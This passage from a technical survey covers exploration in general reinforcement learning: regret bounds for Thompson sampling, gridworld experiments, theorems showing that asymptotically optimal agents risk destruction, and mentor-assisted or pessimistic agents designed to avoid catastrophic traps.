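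Their theorem says that any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment, if the discount weights are always positive, never increase, and give an effective horizon that grows more slowly than t. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions. The proof turns discounted losses into undiscounted ones. If from step t_0 on the discounted shortfall against any competing policy stays below ε, the total reward lost by step m is at most

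t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + ((1+ε)/(1−ε)) · H_m(ε).

After division by m, the first term goes to zero as m grows, and the second is at most about ε, which can be arbitrarily small. The third goes to zero only if the horizon is short compared with m.

Each condition on the weights rules out a way for an agent to lose reward without losing value. If every second weight were zero, an agent could earn nothing at those steps and still count as optimal. Weights that swing between high and low values allow a milder version of this problem, because reward lost at low-weight steps has little effect on value. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, the agent could repeatedly explore for a fixed fraction of the horizon, each time losing an amount of reward proportional to the total so far.

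Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. Suppose the agent's first action chooses between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by 0 forever, and a reward of 1/2 forever. With γ = 0.9, the first option is worth 0.65 and the second 0.5, so the optimal discounted policy takes the first. Its regret after m steps is m/2 − 10 for m > 20.

Geometric discounting satisfies the conditions on the weights, but it makes recoverability a very strong requirement. Suppose a bad policy can always leave the agent three unrewarded steps away from a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 27% of the remaining value during those three steps, whatever its age, so the environment is not recoverable. It would be recoverable only if the way back became faster and faster over time. With the weights γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, the agent loses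 about 1.5% at step 10,000 and 0.15% at step one million. The horizon for ε = 0.1 grows from about 470 steps to about 4,600 over that period, which is still slow enough for the theorem. Under this kind of discounting, every finite-state process in which the agent can always get from one important state to another is recoverable, even if the agent cannot observe the states directly.

Inq's theorem excludes these weights because their horizon is unbounded. So for many ordinary environments with delays but no permanent mistakes, the known proofs establish either strong optimality under geometric discounting or sublinear regret under more far-sighted discounting. Sublinear regret does not imply optimality in mean either, as shown by the bandit agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

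### The cost of trying one model at a time

None of these guarantees covers how well Thompson sampling does early on, when a Bayes-optimal agent can do much better. Leike and colleagues compare the two on a set of n bandits, each with n + 1 arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 1 − ε. One of the other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent does not know which one gives 1.

With n = 100, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever, because it expects to lose more reward searching for a slightly better arm than it would gain by finding one. Its regret over 100 steps is 5. Thompson sampling never pulls the first arm, since that arm is not the best in any of the 100 bandits. It tries the others until it finds the one that gives a reward. This takes about 50 pulls on average, so its regret is about 50.

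This figure assumes that the agent draws again after every pull. If it stayed with each arm for 22 steps, as the algorithm requires when the horizon cutoff is 0.1, it would try only five arms in 100 steps and its regret would be about 97.

Over a longer period, the comparison reverses. The Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.05 at every step, so its regret reaches 50 by step 1,000, while the agent that resamples after every pull loses nothing more once it has found the best arm. But at γ = 0.9, rewards that late hardly count. In the discounted reward that the Bayes-optimal agent maximizes, it earns 0.95 and the Thompson sampler earns about 0.1.

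The choice of prior can reduce this early loss. AIXI's class of environments can include the Bayesian mixture ξ itself. If the prior gives ξ a probability of 99%, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy on 99% of its draws, and the remaining 1% provide the exploration AIXI lacks.

Thompson sampling also misses some experiments that would sacrifice little reward. Suppose the bandit had one more arm, which gave no reward but revealed which arm was best. Pulling it once would sacrifice only one step's reward, but Thompson sampling would never pull it, because it acts as if it already knew which bandit it faced, and an agent that knew this would have no use for the information. Leike and colleagues report that Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári found the same weakness in both Thompson sampling and optimism, using a bandit problem where the most efficient exploration requires actions that the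 agent already knows to be inferior.

### Small tests in gridworlds

For *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis supervised by Leike and Hutter, Aslanides (2016) ran some of the first experiments comparing these agents. The test environment was a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent there. Each move between tiles carried a penalty of 1. The agents' models differed only in the dispenser's location. A typical experiment had 50 runs of 200 steps with γ = 0.99, and the agents planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures.

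Thompson sampling plans in only one model at a time, which reduces the computation needed for planning by a factor equal to the number of models. But it learned much more slowly than the Bayesian agent, and none of its 50 runs found the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides attributes this to its tendency to commit to irrelevant or poor policies. It still did better than Q-learning with random exploration, a standard method that learns the values of actions without a model.

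Cohen, Catt and Hutter later used the same software to compare Thompson sampling with BayesExp and Inq, again over 50 runs. All three performed about equally well on 10 × 10 grids. On 20 × 20 grids, Inq and BayesExp were about equal and both beat Thompson sampling. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say this is probably because the Thompson sampling agent had no reward to aim for when the sampled model put the dispenser out of the planner's reach, so it moved at random.

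These experiments test only a rough approximation of the algorithm in the theorem. Aslanides used the six-step planning horizon in place of the effective horizon, which is 230 steps for γ = 0.99 and a cutoff of 0.1. A six-step planner cannot work out the long policies the agent is supposed to follow, so some of the poor results may come from the planner and not from Thompson sampling.

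## Exploration, traps and safety

An agent that has landed in an inescapable "hell" still counts as asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter thought this was unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Sunehag and Hutter pointed out the same weakness in bounds on the number of mistakes, including their own. An agent that destroys itself at step 1 makes only one mistake, so it can easily satisfy such a bound. Aiming only for the fewest mistakes can therefore be "a very bad idea". Asymptotic optimality can even require an agent to enter a trap, because what looks like a trap may lead to a high reward.

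No agent can do well in every environment, whichever optimality criterion is used. Sunehag and Hutter repeat an example from Hutter's 2005 book, in which the first of two actions leads to heaven, a reward of 1 forever, and the second leads to hell, a reward of 0 forever. In another environment the two are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in before it acts, so it picks the first action with the same probability p in both. Its expected value is p in one and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them that value is at most 1/2. Its regret there is at least m/2 after m steps, which is not sublinear. Yet every agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments, because its actions make no difference from step 2 onwards.

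### Why trying everything is dangerous

In the heaven-and-hell example, the agent faces the danger once. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied dangers that keep returning. Their main theorem concerns events, which are sets of infinite histories. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and following some computable plan for k steps from that situation would cause the event with probability above a fixed ε > 0. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible".

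"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" leaves the definition of destruction open. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations and rewards. The paper calls an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction becomes inaccessible.

The theorem also requires the **No Heaven Assumption**, which is that the value the agent can achieve in the true environment does not approach 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not at nearly every step that matters to it. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, so the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

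The proof takes a dangerous plan of m steps and shows that the agent completes it infinitely often if the opportunity keeps returning.

1. Suppose the agent completes the plan only n times. Build an environment ν that matches the true environment μ until the plan has been completed once more, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A program can compute ν, so ν is in the class.
2. The agent never triggers the change, so it behaves the same way in ν as in μ. By the No Heaven Assumption, its value stays below 1 by some margin.
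3. Whenever the agent is one step short of that extra completion, the optimal value in ν is 1. If this happens infinitely often, the gap does not go to zero and the agent is not strongly optimal.
4. For a one-step plan, the agent is one step short every time the opportunity arises, so it must take that step infinitely often. It is then infinitely often one step short of completing a two-step plan, so it must complete that as well, and so on for any length.
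5. Each completion destroys the agent with probability at least ε. With ε = 0.01, its chance of surviving 1,000 separate attempts is about one in 23,000. Its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunity for it stops arising. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself, as a person can with something as simple as a pen. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program. The formal definition also covers other harmless cases, such as an agent that has moved somewhere safe, or one whose risk per attempt shrinks to zero. The theorem gives no time limit, so destruction could be extremely far off.

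They state a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, where the opportunity must arise at a positive share of all steps. Its proof appears to have a gap for plans longer than one step. Weak optimality rules out being one step short of the end of a plan at a positive share of steps, but step 4 also needs to rule out rare cases. Suppose up gives 1/2, down gives 0, and the tenth down in a row destroys the agent. With γ = 0.9, even if the tenth down led to a reward of 1 forever, the plan would be worth only 0.9^9, or about 0.39, so an agent that plays up has no reason to start. It would fall short of the optimum only partway through a run of downs, which weak optimality permits if such runs are rare. Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, which Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling.

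### How much depends on the assumption

Without the No Heaven Assumption, step 2 fails. If the agent already earns close to the maximum reward of 1 at every timestep, an untried plan cannot offer much more, so optimality does not require the agent to try it. The designers could in principle stop an agent from exploring by promising it near-maximal rewards forever, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter say this would basically freeze its policy.

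They also say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when the assumption fails. This makes sense for BayesExp and Inq, which explore to gain information, since an untested possibility always leaves some information to gain. The claim is less clear for Thompson sampling, which follows only plans that are optimal in the environment it has drawn. If staying put already yields a reward of 1 at every step, the agent has no reason to move to a second source of the same reward.

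AIXI's failure to explore looks more sensible in this light. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example with γ = 0.9 in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives no reward at first. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this never changing and spreads the rest over dates when the action might start to give a reward of 1. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. Once the agent has tried it at step 100 and received no reward, another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

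### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Sunehag and Hutter suggest an agent that starts pessimistically, by ruling out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment in its class, and then chooses optimistically among the rest. The bounds on mistakes still apply to the environments that remain, but the agent may have ruled out the best action. In the heaven-and-hell example, it rules out both actions and has to reconsider them. The same happens in the class of all computable environments, because every action leads to disaster in at least one of them.

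Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its action. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that people trust. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. If the horizon is bounded and Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, two things hold with probability 1:

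- The probability of deferring goes to zero, for the same reason that Inq's probability of exploring does.
- Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to any ε.

The experiments with Mentee used 10 × 10 grids where about one cell in five held a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps, while the other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

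Mentee is only as safe as its mentor when it explores, and it has no safety guarantee when it acts on its own. It could generalise badly and enter a trap that the mentor never showed it. The performance guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, and in a trap both would do equally badly.

### Pessimism about the unprecedented

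In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) made the agent cautious even when it acts on its own. Their agent ranks its models of the environment by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value among these models. This is Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic rule with the maximum over models replaced by a minimum.

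Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also has a mentor. At each step, it samples one model of the environment and one of the mentor from its posterior. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value under the sampled models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. Under geometric discounting, it has the same two guarantees as Mentee.

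The agent also has a safety guarantee. For any event E that a program can recognise from the history within chosen limits on time and memory, the agent probably never causes E for the first time if β is high enough, though the mentor might. The designers do not have to know how to describe E.

The proof reverses the trick in the Curiosity theorem. Let μ_E be an environment that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, both environments fit the history equally well, so no observation can shift the balance between them. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent keeps, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

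(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. If that is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led training could greatly raise the probability of the true environment. That would raise the probability of μ_E in proportion, but an event that takes a long program to describe would still need a very high β.

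The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also avoid causing an unprecedented success. Still, the agent does more than copy its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time, whatever β is. The algorithm is intractable except for very simple classes of models.

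### Learning when to ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. The agent can ask a mentor for help. They want the agent's product to approach the mentor's as the number of steps T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero.

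They assume "local generalisation", which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. A counterexample shows that this assumption is not enough by itself. Situations are points on a line divided into many sections, each with its own safe action, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from getting help in one. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks for help in only 1,000 of them. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe.

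The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no error is catastrophic. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which keeps its errors rare. To limit the harm from each error, it asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor demonstrated the action the agent is about to take.

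In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this to earning reward in Markov decision processes with permanent mistakes and infinitely many states. Unlike asymptotic optimality, which they criticise, their definition of regret counts all the reward lost by falling into a trap, because it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path. They prove that both regret and the number of requests for help can be sublinear. Two earlier papers proved regret guarantees of this kind, but only for finitely many states.

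This result requires stronger assumptions than Hutter's, including the Markov property and a way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. The agent may also need to ask for help often. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on requests over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, that is about 3% of a million steps for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10.

A mentor may not be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lets the agent do nothing, for a reward of 0. Acting can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The paper assumes that acting is beneficial in one known situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from it. The agent acts only within a trusted region around that situation, and only where the evidence does not show that acting is harmful. Its regret is sublinear if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

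Caution cannot help if every situation is far from the familiar one. Liaw and Plaut consider situations at distance T, where acting might earn 1 every time or lose an amount proportional to T on the first attempt. The agent can learn which is true only by acting, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. This resembles the heaven-and-hell example, even though the agent has a safe option.

### Where mistakes can be undone

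The earlier guarantees remain informative in environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Sunehag and Hutter note that bounds on mistakes are directly meaningful if the same optimal value is available after every possible history. For example, a program that has lost a thousand games of chess can still play the next one well. Leike and colleagues' regret theorem relies on a similar recoverability condition.

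The disagreement is about how far such results apply in the real world. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet unfamiliar situations after deployment, even if it was trained entirely in a laboratory where every error is recoverable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare the assumption of recoverability with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm built for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one built for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

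Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest that artificial agents may need something like parenting. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring might lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time this protection ends, the child should know enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.
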